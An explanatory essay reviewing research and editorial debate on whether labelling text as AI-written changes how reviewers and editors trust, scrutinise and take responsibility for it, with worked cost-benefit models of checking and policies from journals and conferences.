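# Disclosure of AI authorship and how it changes trust, accountability and scrutiny by reviewers and editors

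## Source labels and the people who check text

Suppose a journal editor checks a paragraph about a drug trial that is labeled "written by AI", labeled "written by an expert", or not labeled at all. The text and its mistakes are the same in all three cases. If the editor rewrites more in one case than in another, or catches a wrong dose in one and misses it in another, the labeling caused the difference.

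Such a heading is a source label, meaning words that accompany a text and name who or what wrote it, truly or falsely. A disclosure, or declaration, is a statement by an author, publisher or experimenter that AI wrote or helped write the text. Both matter to editors in practice. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 816 academic authors, 81% of whom had used large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) in their work. Some conferences and journals forbid authors to generate text with these tools, some allow polishing, and some have no rule.

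The people who see source labels at work are checkers, meaning anyone whose task is to review, edit or approve a text that someone or something else drafted. A peer reviewer advises on whether a paper is sound and usually leaves the wording alone. A journal editor decides whether to publish it and may also rewrite it. A translator who revises a draft can compare it with the original, and a code reviewer can run the program. Ordinary readers can do less about a text and have less responsibility for it. They can stop reading a news story they doubt, but that doesn't change the story. A checker who doubts a sentence has to fix it, query it or let it stand, and other people then rely on the result.

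Much of the research on labels concerns readers. Licenji and Hoxha (2026), in *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, reviewed 47 studies of news audiences and found no consistent penalty for stories attributed to AI; most of the results they could extract showed no difference. But those studies measured how credible or trustworthy people found the news, which is a separate matter from what an editor corrects.

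### Trust, scrutiny, discernment and accountability

Trust is a willingness to rely on someone or something that could fail. Akpinar and colleagues distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is behaviour. Scrutiny is the effort a checker puts into examining a text, measured by edits made, time spent, tests run or sources looked up. Discernment is how well a checker separates faulty passages from sound ones. Accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify a judgement or a text to others and bear the consequences.

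Trust, scrutiny, discernment and accountability can each change while the others stay the same. An editor who learns that a regular contributor drafts with AI may think a little less of the contributor but read the next manuscript as carefully as the last, so only trust changes. If a reviewer with a free afternoon spends two hours on a paper instead of one, smooths its sentences and finds the same errors, only scrutiny has increased. Discernment alone improves when a statistics editor learns to spot impossible percentages and, in the same time, flags more of the wrong figures and none of the right ones. Accountability alone can increase if a journal starts to print the handling editor's name on each article, since an editor who was already careful may work as before but now has to answer for mistakes in public.

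Discernment is easy to confuse with general doubt, because a checker who doubts everything will flag many errors. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis of 67 articles on how people judge news, Pfänder and Altay (2025) measured the two separately. If T is the average accuracy rating of true items and F is the average for false items, both on a scale from 0 to 1, then discernment is T − F. Scepticism is the error on true items minus the error on false ones, (1 − T) − F. A warning that lowers T and F by the same amount therefore raises scepticism and leaves discernment unchanged.

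*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 American and British participants. Labeling headlines as AI-generated lowered participants' belief in them and willingness to share them, whether the headlines were true or false. The effect was small, at 2.66 percentage points in the first experiment, compared with 9.33 for a label reading "false".

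### Two opposite predictions

Psychologists have described two habits that lead to opposite expectations about an AI label. The first is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of military cadets, divides the resulting mistakes into omissions, where people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, and commissions, where they act on its bad advice.

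Expertise reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The share of mammograms rated correctly fell when the suggestion was wrong, from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions did not come from a real AI product, which limits what can be inferred about actual hospital software, but this matters less for studying labels because the focus is on what people believed about the source. The strength of the bias also appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, according to the *International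 AI Safety Report 2026*.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer human judgement to a machine's even when the machine performs equally well. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) traces the term to a 2015 paper on people who abandon algorithms after seeing them err. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship USS Vincennes, whose crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner and shot it down in 1988.

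Automation bias would lead an editor to accept AI text with too little checking, while algorithm aversion would lead an editor to rewrite even its sound sentences. Which tendency prevails seems to depend on the task. The business school MIT Sloan describes a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies in which people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment, and avoided it when they thought it less capable. Editors could respond to AI text either way, because they may well consider AI better than most authors at grammar but worse at knowing what a trial showed.

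Kahn and colleagues treat automation bias and aversion to machines as distinct, so a person with little automation bias is not necessarily averse to machines. Such a person may simply accept good advice and reject bad advice, which would be discernment in someone who checks text.

### Recognising AI text without a label

Labels matter because the people who check text mostly cannot tell for themselves which texts a machine wrote. The broadest recent evidence is *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, April 2026), a systematic review of 30 studies of text, images and voices. Recognition rates ranged from 28%, for 20 university language instructors trying to identify machine translations, to 100%, for two expert poets judging poetry. In 17 of the studies, with 2,285 participants in total, the researchers concluded that they could not show people doing better than chance. In six others, with 916 participants,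 they concluded that people did do better than chance.

Text was the hardest medium to judge. Of 24 estimates for text, only two had confidence intervals wholly above 50%. One came from Hungarian readers of narrative texts, who were right 66% of the time. The other came from a small study of online conversation, in which participants were right 85% of the time if they knew beforehand that their partner might be an AI, and 52% if they did not. Accuracy averaged 58%, weighted by sample size, for personal statements, manuscripts and student essays, the material closest to a checker's work. Experienced oral and maxillofacial surgeons who read full-length manuscripts in their own field were right 54% of the time.

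The count of two in 24 probably understates somewhat how well people perform. Ramos calculated each interval from the number of raters, so the interval for a study with two raters could not lie entirely above 50%, however well they did. Two raters of applications to a physical therapy programme scored 97% and 99%. The review also drew on a single database, and Ramos screened only the first 1,200 of 22,541 records, in order of relevance. A wider search is unlikely to change the general finding, though, because studies outside the review had similar results.

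Akpinar and colleagues tested people with a background in machine learning, most of whom held or were pursuing a doctorate. 33 of them saw abstracts without labels and made 98 guesses about whether an abstract was human-written, AI-written or human-written with AI edits. They got 35 right, or 36%, where random guessing would give 33%. Of the 33 abstracts written entirely by a model, they correctly identified three and judged 20 to be entirely human-written.

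In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) likewise found no reliable difference in how 1,054 participants rated the origin of human and machine news texts. That comparison is weaker than the number of participants suggests, since about 98% of the texts came from machines. They also found that accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts and declined after about 30, which may matter more to people who check text all day. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites work in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

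Some people who often use AI for writing can reliably recognise AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired five such annotators to judge 300 non-fiction articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. Four annotators who did not use AI for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles in a first batch as AI-written, but also about half of the human ones, with nearly as much confidence. One of the five frequent users caught fewer than a fifth of the articles from OpenAI's o1-Pro, then a new model, and none after the researchers prompted it to write in a more human way. The skill varies, and an editor can't easily tell which reviewers have it.

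For everyone else, a label may be the only usable evidence of where a text came from. A false label therefore influences them about as much as a true one, and experimenters make use of this.

### The standard experiment

The standard design crosses the true source of a text with its stated source, which gives four combinations.

| | Label reads "human" | Label reads "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| **A human wrote it** | true label | false label |
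| **AI wrote it** | false label | true label |

Comparing the two cells in a row shows the effect of the label, because the text is the same, and comparing the two cells in a column shows the effect of the text, because the label is the same. The average of the two row differences is the overall effect of the label. If the row differences are unequal, the label matters more for one kind of text than for the other. A study that uses only true labels cannot separate the effect of the label from the effect of the text, because its human and AI texts differ in both wording and label.

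Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, asked online workers to choose between a human and an AI version of the same material. For rephrased Wikipedia paragraphs, the workers chose the human version 48.8% of the time with no source labels, 64.8% with true labels and 31.6% with the labels swapped. When the texts were labelled, they tended to choose whichever one was labelled human. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, found a smaller effect when 556 people judged which of two literary passages better matched a given style. Participants picked the AI passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with true labels and 61.5% with swapped ones. Each person saw only one labelling scheme, which kept participants from noticing the manipulation.

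Both experiments showed the two labels side by side, however, so a shift in preference could mean that "human" attracted people or that "AI" put them off. The four-cell table has a similar gap, because every text in it carries a label. If editors change more under "written by AI" than under "written by an expert", the AI label may have raised their scrutiny, or the expert label may have lowered it through deference, which means leaving a text alone because of its supposed author. A journal that wants careful checking should display the AI label in the first case, but might do better to hide the expert's name in the second. Telling the two effects apart requires a group that sees the same text with no label.

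Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, included a group that saw no label. Their 505 participants rated the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy, on a five-point scale. The fallacious comments averaged 3.35 when labelled "written by human", 2.53 with an AI label and 2.40 with no label. The human label therefore made people more lenient, while the AI label did not make them stricter. Participants who saw a human label, with or without a mention of AI assistance, also finished sooner, in roughly 25 minutes against 28 for the rest. The participants were online volunteers, not professional editors. Every comment came from a human with AI assistance, so the experiment varied only the stated source.

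Unlabelled text is not quite a neutral baseline either. Readers in Akpinar and colleagues' study suspected some AI involvement in all three kinds of abstract, including those that humans wrote before ChatGPT existed. If this suspicion grows as AI use spreads, an unlabelled group from 2026 may behave differently from one from a few years earlier.

### Counting edits

When the task is editing, as in experiments with scientific abstracts, a common measure of scrutiny is edit distance: the least number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. A computer finds it by working through the two texts from the start. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of one text and the first j characters of the other, so that D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. Each further value is the smallest of three options:

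- D(i − 1, j) + 1, a deletion
- D(i, j − 1) + 1, an insertion
- D(i − 1, j − 1), plus 1 if the two current characters differ, a substitution

An editor who changes "the data was incomplete" to "the data were incomplete" makes three character edits, replacing "a" with "e" and "s" with "r" and adding a final "e", without changing the meaning. Changing "the drug increased survival" to "the drug decreased survival" reverses the finding with only two edits, replacing "i" with "d" and "n" with "e".

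The amount of editing therefore does not measure its importance. An editor who restyles every sentence can produce an edit distance of several hundred and still leave a reversed result in place, while another who checks the figures and corrects one digit produces a distance of 1. A distance of zero is also ambiguous, because careful reading of a sound paragraph leaves the same text as no reading at all.

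## The case for telling reviewers and editors about AI authorship

The main argument from people who favour disclosure is that reviewers and editors cannot examine every page of every submission closely, so they have to choose where to look, and knowing how a text was produced should help them choose. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) describes in detail what it was like to make these choices without that knowledge on the program committee of SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference whose deadline coincided with the public release of the language model GPT-5.6.

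The conference received about 50% more submissions than the committee expected. Kretschmer had 42 papers to review and judged at least 12 of them to be low-quality work that relied heavily on AI. Half of these were bad enough to reject without outside reviewers. The other half were harder to detect. Experts gave one of them positive scores after reading its polished opening pages, and did not notice that the proofs later on had no substance. One team admitted, in its reply to the reviewers, that it had never read its own submission. LLMs had written all of it, and the team wanted to see whether such papers could get past human referees. It also planned to use the referees' comments to train its paper-writing model.

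Kretschmer suspects that machine-written papers explain the rise in submissions, and the numbers roughly fit. If submissions grow by half, a third of the new total is extra, which is close to 12 of 42, or 29%. But the count of 12 is one committee member's judgement of one pile of anonymous papers, and people are generally poor at recognising AI text, so the true count could be higher or lower. Submissions have also grown at conferences other than SODA. *Explaining the New Policies*, from STOC, another leading conference in theoretical computer science, lists a 66% increase at ITCS, a third theory conference, and a rise from 20,000 to 60,000 submissions in one year at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

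The experts who praised the empty paper were following normal practice. SODA's rules let the committee decide whether to read past the first ten pages, as is standard in the field. The start of a human-written paper is often a good guide to the rest, because someone who can explain a result clearly for ten pages has usually worked through the proof. But a language model can write a fluent introduction to a proof that does not exist, so a reviewer who knows that a model wrote the paper has a reason to check the proof first.

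Without a declaration, reviewers have to guess from the prose whether AI wrote a paper, and some now act on their guesses. In the public statement *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*, reviewers decline to review papers whose prose appears to be mostly AI-generated. They argue that peer review normally assumes authors chose their claims deliberately and can defend them, and that AI prose weakens the grounds for that assumption. They accept that such prose is an imperfect sign of how involved the authors were, and would prefer journals and conferences to give reviewers better assurance before sending papers out. Their policy will sometimes penalise people who wrote every word themselves. An honest declaration could prevent this.

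### What authors should declare

Kretschmer wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosures of AI use, and academics to treat them as a serious part of research. Kretschmer's basic reason is that openness in scientific writing is always responsible, so authors in doubt should give more detail than they strictly need to. Kretschmer follows this advice in the essay, naming the model and its tasks, which included finding examples, searching for legal precedents and helping with the bibliography, and stating that a human wrote all of the text.

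An obvious difficulty is that SODA already required disclosure. Kretschmer says the rule looked sensible but was so vague and had so many gaps that it was effectively useless. Authors who broke it were rarely disciplined, and only a few well-meaning authors gave enough detail to help a reviewer. Kretschmer concludes that the rules should be more demanding, but concedes that disclosure will not solve everything. Kretschmer replies to colleagues who want to keep things as they have always been that most of their arguments leave out critical facts about the current situation. Most colleagues Kretschmer has spoken to did not know how much AI use and abuse there was in conference publishing.

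This evidence shows that there is a problem more clearly than it shows that disclosure would solve it. People who submit a paper they have never read are unlikely to describe honestly how they made it, and few authors of any kind declare AI use. The case for disclosure is stronger for honest authors, whose declarations could help reviewers if the authors knew what to write.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes recommendations that many medical journals follow, and in January 2026 it added a section on AI (ICMJE, 2026). The section says that editors should ask authors whether and how they used AI, and that authors should answer. The committee regards using AI to correct spelling and grammar as generally acceptable, but wants editors to consider AI-generated content in the context of the work. In every case, authors should check that their content is accurate.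 AI tools cannot be authors, and mentioning AI use only in the cover letter is not enough, according to Journal Metrics. ICMJE also warns editors that authors may not disclose AI use even when asked, so it evidently thinks editors should ask even though some answers will be false.

Tiffany Leung of JMIR Publications, a publisher of health research journals, makes the argument from scarcity most directly. *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality* (Leung, 2026) compares an AI disclosure to a statement of funding or conflicts of interest. A funding statement does not show that a trial is wrong, but it gives a reviewer reason to look hard at any comparison that favours the sponsor's drug. An AI disclosure can work in the same way if it specifies what the tool did, where the authors applied it and who verified the results. If authors write in a review article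 that they "used AI in preparing this manuscript", the reviewer learns almost nothing. If they write instead that a model extracted the side-effect counts from 40 trial reports and that one author compared ten of them with the originals, the reviewer knows to start with the other 30. Leung wants authors to describe such uses in the methods section, where they would report any other instrument.

Huiberts goes further in *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, arguing that naming the model that proved particular lemmas only distributes credit, and that authors should write a full methods section, a page long if necessary. Mathematicians never needed one while they all worked in much the same way. Huiberts gives the example of popso, a program for solving optimisation problems that Huiberts calls "vibe coded", meaning that an AI model wrote the code at its developer's request.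 The developer wrote little about the process beyond a joke, and advertised popso as written from scratch and already solving more problems than two established programs, HiGHS and SCIP. But comments that the model left in the code showed that it had used other solvers as a direct reference, and the developer had tuned the program on the same problems used to test it. Anyone judging popso needed those details far more than the fact that an AI wrote it.

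Other conferences also require disclosure, but only when the AI use is substantive. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026), in *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, announced that FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, would end its ban on AI-generated text and require authors to disclose substantive uses. STOC has a similar requirement and exempts minor copy-editing of the authors' own words. It also suggests that every paper include an "AI methodology" paragraph, even one stating that the authors used no AI. If most authors follow the suggestion, a missing paragraph will stand out. STOC reviewers must also describe their own AI use.

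Authors seem to need clearer instructions. Oxford University Press' *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026) cites a survey in which 74% of researchers were unclear about when to disclose AI use. Many also fear that disclosure will lower readers' trust in them. Washington University in St. Louis' *The Disclosure Tax* partly addresses that fear. It explains that a precise statement exposes an author to less suspicion than a blanket "we used AI", which readers can take to mean that AI helped with the central ideas when it helped only with the grammar.

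### When checking pays

Even a precise declaration is useful only if it changes what the reviewer does. Fonseca (2026) asked what reviewers would do differently in *AI-generated conference submissions*, on a mailing list for programming-language researchers. Reviewers might trust an AI-assisted paper less, but Fonseca pointed out that they might have reason to trust it more, since AI lets authors produce machine-checked proofs in a reasonable time. According to *AI Disclosure Without Protection*, journal and conference guidance for reviewers has covered reviewers' own use of AI and does not appear to explain how they should weigh or interpret an author's declaration.

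One answer is to compare the cost of a check with its expected benefit. Let *p* be the chance that a text contains an error, *d* the chance that a check catches the error, *M* the cost of missing it and *k* the cost of the check. Checking pays when

*p* × *d* × *M* > *k*, or equivalently when *p* > *k* / (*d* × *M*).

These figures are invented to show how the rule works. A check takes 10 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and each missed error takes up 300 minutes of someone's time later. Checking saves time overall when the error rate is above 10 / (0.8 × 300), or about 4.2%.

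Suppose an editor has 50 texts by humans, of which 2% contain an error, and 50 by AI, of which 10% do. Without labels, the editor knows only that 6% of all the texts contain an error. That is above 4.2%, so the editor should check all 100. With labels, the editor should check only the AI texts.

| What the editor checks | Minutes spent checking | Expected errors missed | Cost of misses, in minutes | Total, in minutes |
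|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 6 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| All 100 texts | 1,000 | 1.2 | 360 | 1,360 |
| Only the 50 AI texts | 500 | 2 | 600 | 1,100 |

The labels save 500 minutes of checking. They also let through human errors that a check would have caught, for an expected loss of 240 minutes, so the net gain is 260 minutes.

In this example the whole benefit comes from checking human text less, because checking one human text takes 10 minutes and saves only 4.8 on average. Deferring to an expert label can therefore be a sensible use of time. If editors in an experiment change less under an expert label, that alone does not show that they made a mistake. Whether they did depends on how many errors experts make and how serious those errors are.

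With a different mix of texts, the label has the opposite effect. If 80 of the 100 texts are human and 20 are AI, the average error rate is 3.6%, and an editor without labels should check nothing. With labels, the editor should check the 20 AI texts, which takes 200 minutes and saves 480.

The harm from a missed error matters just as much. If a wrong drug dose takes 3,000 minutes to put right, the threshold falls to about 0.4%, and the editor should check both kinds of text regardless of label. The label then helps only if the editor lacks time to check everything. An editor with 500 minutes will catch 2.4 errors on average by checking 50 of the original 100 texts at random, or four by checking the 50 AI texts. The SODA committee, whose workload grew faster than its supply of reviewers, is closer to this position. On the same mailing list, Sassone (2026) warned in *AI-generated conference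 submissions* that the system will break down once it takes longer to verify a paper than to produce one. Labels can help editors decide which papers to check first, but cannot shorten the queue much if most papers need checking.

Real editors can also skim, which the rule ignores by treating a check as all or nothing. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a formal version in which the checker chooses how long to look. If an error is present and takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), so each extra minute finds less than the one before. Let *c* be the later cost of a missed error and *R* the time needed to repair one that the checker finds. Checking is worthwhile only above an error rate of

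*q*† = κ / (*c* − *R*),

and above it the best checking time is κ × ln(*q* / *q*†), where *q* is the text's error rate. With κ at 5 minutes, repairs at 10 and misses at 600, the threshold is about 0.85%.

Labels help less in Lijo's model. A 10-minute check that catches 80% of errors implies a κ of about 6.2 minutes. Ignoring repair time, an editor with the invented pile and no labels should spend about 6.6 minutes on every text. With labels, the editor should spend 9.8 minutes on each AI text and none on the human ones. Total checking time falls from about 660 minutes to 490, and about two errors get through either way. The net gain is roughly 180 minutes instead of 260, because an editor without labels can now do a partial check rather than a full check or none. Almost all of the gain is saved checking time. This agrees with the paper's general result that, as long as checking is worthwhile,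 a checker who knows the true error rate lets errors through at the rate *q*†, however good or bad the drafts are.

### When the assumed error rates are wrong

All these gains depend on the editor knowing roughly how often each kind of author makes mistakes. Suppose 8% of the human texts in the invented pile actually contain errors. Skipping them still saves 500 minutes but now loses 960. If the two rates are the reverse of what the editor believes, with 10% for humans and 2% for AI, checking only the AI texts loses 2,060 minutes in total, more than checking nothing would.

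Error rates can also change faster than editors' beliefs about them. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, gives an example in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). Among 656 mathematics papers posted on the preprint server arXiv before August 2026, 5.95% had a major error, meaning that a central claim needed reworking. Among 137 papers from August and September, the figure was 1.46%. An editor who checks papers only when the error rate is above 4.2% would check every paper based on the older figure and none based on the newer one. The newer figure represents only two papers, so the size of the fall is uncertain. But Gehrunger also reports that many colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, which sometimes catches serious mistakes. If this explains the fall, a declaration of AI use on some of these papers would be a sign of fewer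 errors. A label reading only "AI-assisted" would not distinguish them from papers whose authors never read the proofs, which is another reason to ask what the AI did.

A checker loses more time by trusting a source too much than by trusting it too little. In Lijo's model, a checker who believes errors are *m* times rarer than they are loses κ × (*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes per draft, provided the checker still does some checking. With κ at 5 minutes, the checker loses about 33 minutes per draft by believing errors are ten times rarer than they are, and about 7 by believing they are ten times more common. An editor unsure how reliable human authors are should therefore keep checking some of their texts.

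An editor would have to audit many drafts from a source to show that its work can safely go unchecked. Lijo calculates that being 95% confident that the error rate is below a threshold *q*† takes about 3 / *q*† error-free drafts, or 71 for a threshold of 4.2%. Authors with a true error rate of 2% would produce 71 error-free drafts in a row only about a quarter of the time, so an editor would usually need a larger sample that allows for a few errors. Few journals are likely to have audited human and AI manuscripts on that scale, and any results would go out of date as the models changed.

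Lijo also tested what happens when a checker receives the wrong error rate, using only AI reviewers. The reviewer, a Claude model, checked short financial briefs with nine figures each and could look up any figure in the company's filings. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so a full check was worthwhile above an error rate of 4.5%. When the reviewer received the true rate, it followed the simple rule almost exactly. At 2% it checked nothing in three out of four reviews, and from 10% upwards it checked every line.

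Lijo then told the reviewer, a model, that 3% of drafts contained an error when the true figure was 30%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error, so the false rate led to missed errors only by making it check less. Telling the model to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

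These results do not carry over directly to human editors, who are seldom given an error rate or a penalty for each mistake. However, the human label in Nahar and colleagues' experiment had a similar effect on people, even though it came with no error rate.

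## The case for holding authors responsible without a declaration

Supporters of disclosure assume that reviewers learn something useful from being told that AI wrote a text. Some editors doubt this and would rather hold authors responsible for every sentence, however they produced it. Some reviewers and conference organisers do want to know how a paper was produced, but they don't think a declaration is enough, so they look for other evidence that a human has thought the work through.

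### Authors answer for every word

Harlan Krumholz, a Yale professor of medicine who edits the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* (JACC), published an editorial there in 2026 called *AI in medical writing: why JACC does not require disclosure*. *The Responsibility of Authorship in the AI Era* (Cademartiri, 2026) explains that under this policy, authors who use AI only as a writing tool need not disclose it, while those who use it to conduct research must report it as a method. In both cases, authors remain responsible for what they publish.

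The distinction makes sense for a clinical trial. Suppose a team uses a model to measure 2,000 heart scans. Measurement errors change the results, and nobody can find them by reading the paper, so readers need to know which model the team used and how they tested it. If the same team asks a chatbot to cut its abstract from 300 words to 250, a reviewer can compare the shorter abstract with the tables, and knowing who shortened it doesn't help. Cademartiri, a specialist in heart imaging, adds that an invented reference is equally false whether it came from ChatGPT, a careless researcher or an exhausted junior colleague.

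JACC is unusual in not asking authors whether they used AI in their writing. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* (Matsubara, 2026) reports that almost all journals require full disclosure, and JACC itself seems to have done so until recently. *State of the Art Review Discusses Risk and Potential of AI in Clinical Trials* (American College of Cardiology, 2024) describes a review article that cited JACC's policy as an example of the disclosure rules that journals need. In a JACC podcast (2025), a year before the editorial, Krumholz discussed AI as "a tool, not a ghostwriter". But if a journal doesn't ask authors about their writing, its editors have little way of knowing whether a model was a tool or a ghostwriter.

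Cademartiri also questions whether declarations are fair to researchers whose first language isn't English, since AI helps them write as clearly as native speakers, who don't have to label that advantage. One such researcher started The Philosophers' Cocoon's *How reviewers think about (journal-permitted and) declared AI usage* (2025), a discussion on a forum for philosophers. The researcher had written a paper unaided, used AI to correct and smooth the English, and declared this as the journal asked, but then wondered whether referees would think less of the work. The first person to reply said the declaration would make them view the manuscript slightly less favourably. Another pointed out that nobody has to disclose a word suggested by a PhD supervisor, and saw no reason to treat the same word differently when AI suggested it.

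A third commenter, also not a native speaker, was less comfortable, because much of the skill in analytic philosophy lies in phrasing an idea and building a well-structured argument around it. A model that reorganises a paper may therefore supply part of what the referee is judging. This is a problem for JACC's rule outside medicine, since a reviewer of a drug trial can check the prose against separate results, while in philosophy the prose is most of the research. Even in a medical paper, a model can suggest an interpretation that appears in the discussion section, and it isn't obvious whether an author who accepts it has used a writing tool or a research method.

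Other medical editors set different limits on AI use. Barbara Casadei, who edits *JAMA Cardiology*, told a panel at a 2026 cardiology congress that authors may use AI to polish their language but not to write a paper, an editorial or even a letter (Women As One, *AI & academic publishing in a changing scientific landscape*, 2026). Editors of *The Journal of Clinical Psychiatry* take a middle position. In *On the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Publishing* (2026), Goldberg, Freeman and colleagues compare some uses of AI to getting help from a librarian, a thesaurus or a medical writer. They consider disclosure important for transparency, but think it does not address deeper concerns about scientific integrity and the ownership of ideas.

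### Turner's objections to mandatory disclosure

Stephen Turner, who teaches at the University of Virginia, agrees with Krumholz and has tried to make the best case against disclosure rules. In *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, Turner (2026) argues that reviewers have to check the evidence and references whatever the author declares, and that a declaration doesn't make them better at it. Humans also misspecify statistical models and cite the wrong paper, and Turner thinks they do so at least as often as AI does. If that is right, a reviewer gains nothing by looking harder at AI text. Turner gives no figures, though, and the relative error rates probably vary by field and AI model.

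Turner also thinks that journals cannot enforce the rule. An AI detector only examines the finished text, so it can't show an editor that an author asked a chatbot for the central argument and then wrote every sentence by hand. Because dishonest authors can leave the disclosure box empty, only honest ones have to explain themselves.

Authors who disclose AI use may be judged more harshly for it. Turner expects reviewers who see such a disclosure to become suspicious before they read the paper. He cites a study in which readers rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had helped, though he notes that it did not study peer review. Reviewers may also think that authors who declare no AI use are lying. Turner has noticed that some people who use AI for their own writing dismiss other people's papers as obviously ChatGPT. Matsubara adds that journals rarely state how they evaluate disclosures,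 so authors who fear a lower score have nothing to reassure them.

It is less clear how much of this suspicion a declaration causes. Readers already suspect AI in unlabelled papers, so dropping the declaration would not end the suspicion. Not all declarations reach the referee, either. One frequent referee on The Philosophers' Cocoon wished that journals would pass on what authors had said about AI. No journal had ever done so for this referee, though perhaps no author had declared any use. A declaration that reviewers never see can't prejudice or help them.

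The objection that seems hardest to answer is about where to set the threshold for declaring AI use. Turner starts with a use nobody would want declared, fixing a typo, and moves up in small steps: correcting grammar, shortening a sentence, tightening an argument, reorganising paragraphs, suggesting the argument, and writing the whole discussion section. According to Turner, most people would reject the last of these, but they disagree about where declaration should start. The threshold is also likely to change. A 1990s paper that declared the use of a spellchecker would look silly now, and once most writing involves some AI, declaring its use will tell a reviewer very little.

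This is a strong objection to a yes-or-no box, but a weaker one to the kind of statement Leung recommends, in which authors specify what the tool did. A reviewer who reads that a model shortened the introduction can decide that it doesn't matter, without the journal having to settle the question in advance. Leung advises authors in doubt to disclose, since a short statement is easier to make than a later explanation of why there wasn't one. Leung and Krumholz disagree about disclosing AI's use in prose, but both want authors to describe AI's role in research in the methods section, and both hold authors fully accountable.

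Turner still requires students to disclose their AI use, and admits that this is awkward. The purpose is different because students write to develop abilities they don't yet have, and Turner wants to know what they practised. But after reading many such statements this semester, Turner is less sure of the rule's value, finding that even an accurate statement doesn't show whether the student learned anything.

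### When reviewers are short of time

Cademartiri argues that reviewers should spend less time asking whether AI wrote a sentence and more time checking that the science is sound, the references are real and the conclusions follow. This is good advice for a single paper, but it is harder to follow with many papers. At four hours a paper, the 42 papers that Kretschmer had to review for SODA 2027 would take 168 hours, or more than four working weeks. A reviewer who can't spend that long, and knows nothing about how the authors produced the papers, has to use something else to decide which ones to check closely, such as a familiar name or a well-written first page.

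Krumholz and Turner reasonably reply that a declaration helps a reviewer choose what to check only if careless authors make one. The team that submitted a paper to SODA without reading it had no reason to do so. It may be better to get authors to do the checking, since they know their data and have one paper to check instead of 42.

Whether they will do it depends partly on what happens when they don't. The rule for when a check pays applies to authors too, with the same *p*, *d* and *k*. The cost of a missed error becomes *s* × *L*, where *L* is the author's loss if someone else finds the error and traces it to the author, and *s* is the chance of that. An author who cares only about getting caught will check when

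*p* × *d* × *s* × *L* > *k*.

Suppose a thorough check takes 10 hours, the chance of an error is 10%, and the check catches 80% of errors. If others would find half of the errors that get through, the author should check if getting caught would be worse than losing 250 hours of work (10 / (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5)). If others would find only one in 20, getting caught would have to be worse than losing 2,500 hours, which is over a year of full-time work.

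Most scientists also check because they want to be right, so the calculation describes the minority whom a rule has to deter. Holding that minority responsible works only if somebody finds their errors, and in peer review the people best placed to find them are the same overworked reviewers. A declaration would not raise *s* much if these authors lied in it. A journal that relies on responsibility alone therefore has to investigate errors after publication and act on them. Until it does, careless authors face no penalty, even if the journal states that they are fully responsible.

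### Reviewers who want signs of human judgement

Krumholz thinks a reader can judge a text without knowing how the author wrote it. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, and Auyon Siddiq, who studies decisions and operations at UCLA, disagree. They maintain the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*, last updated in September 2026. Its signatories decline to review a paper if the parts they have seen suggest that AI generated most of the prose.

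They argue that reviewers' judgement is scarce, because reviewers volunteer it and AI has increased the number of papers that need it. A reviewer of machine-written prose may spend a weekend analysing an argument that its authors never considered. Reviewers can choose how to spend their unpaid time, and their choices affect what authors think is worth submitting. Some referees had reached the same conclusion independently. In November 2025, the referee on The Philosophers' Cocoon who wanted to see declarations also expected to turn down more requests after seeing papers that were bad "in a new way".

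Hullman and Siddiq limit the commitment in several ways. They do not oppose generative AI or rule out its use in scientific writing, and they do not want editors to accept or reject papers on evidence of AI text alone. They set no standard of proof and ask only that reviewers have reasonable grounds and know the limits of their evidence. They do not excuse reviewers who break confidentiality by uploading manuscripts to outside detection services. They do not see judging papers by their prose as a lasting solution, and they hope the refusals will push journals and conferences to find stronger assurance that authors were involved.

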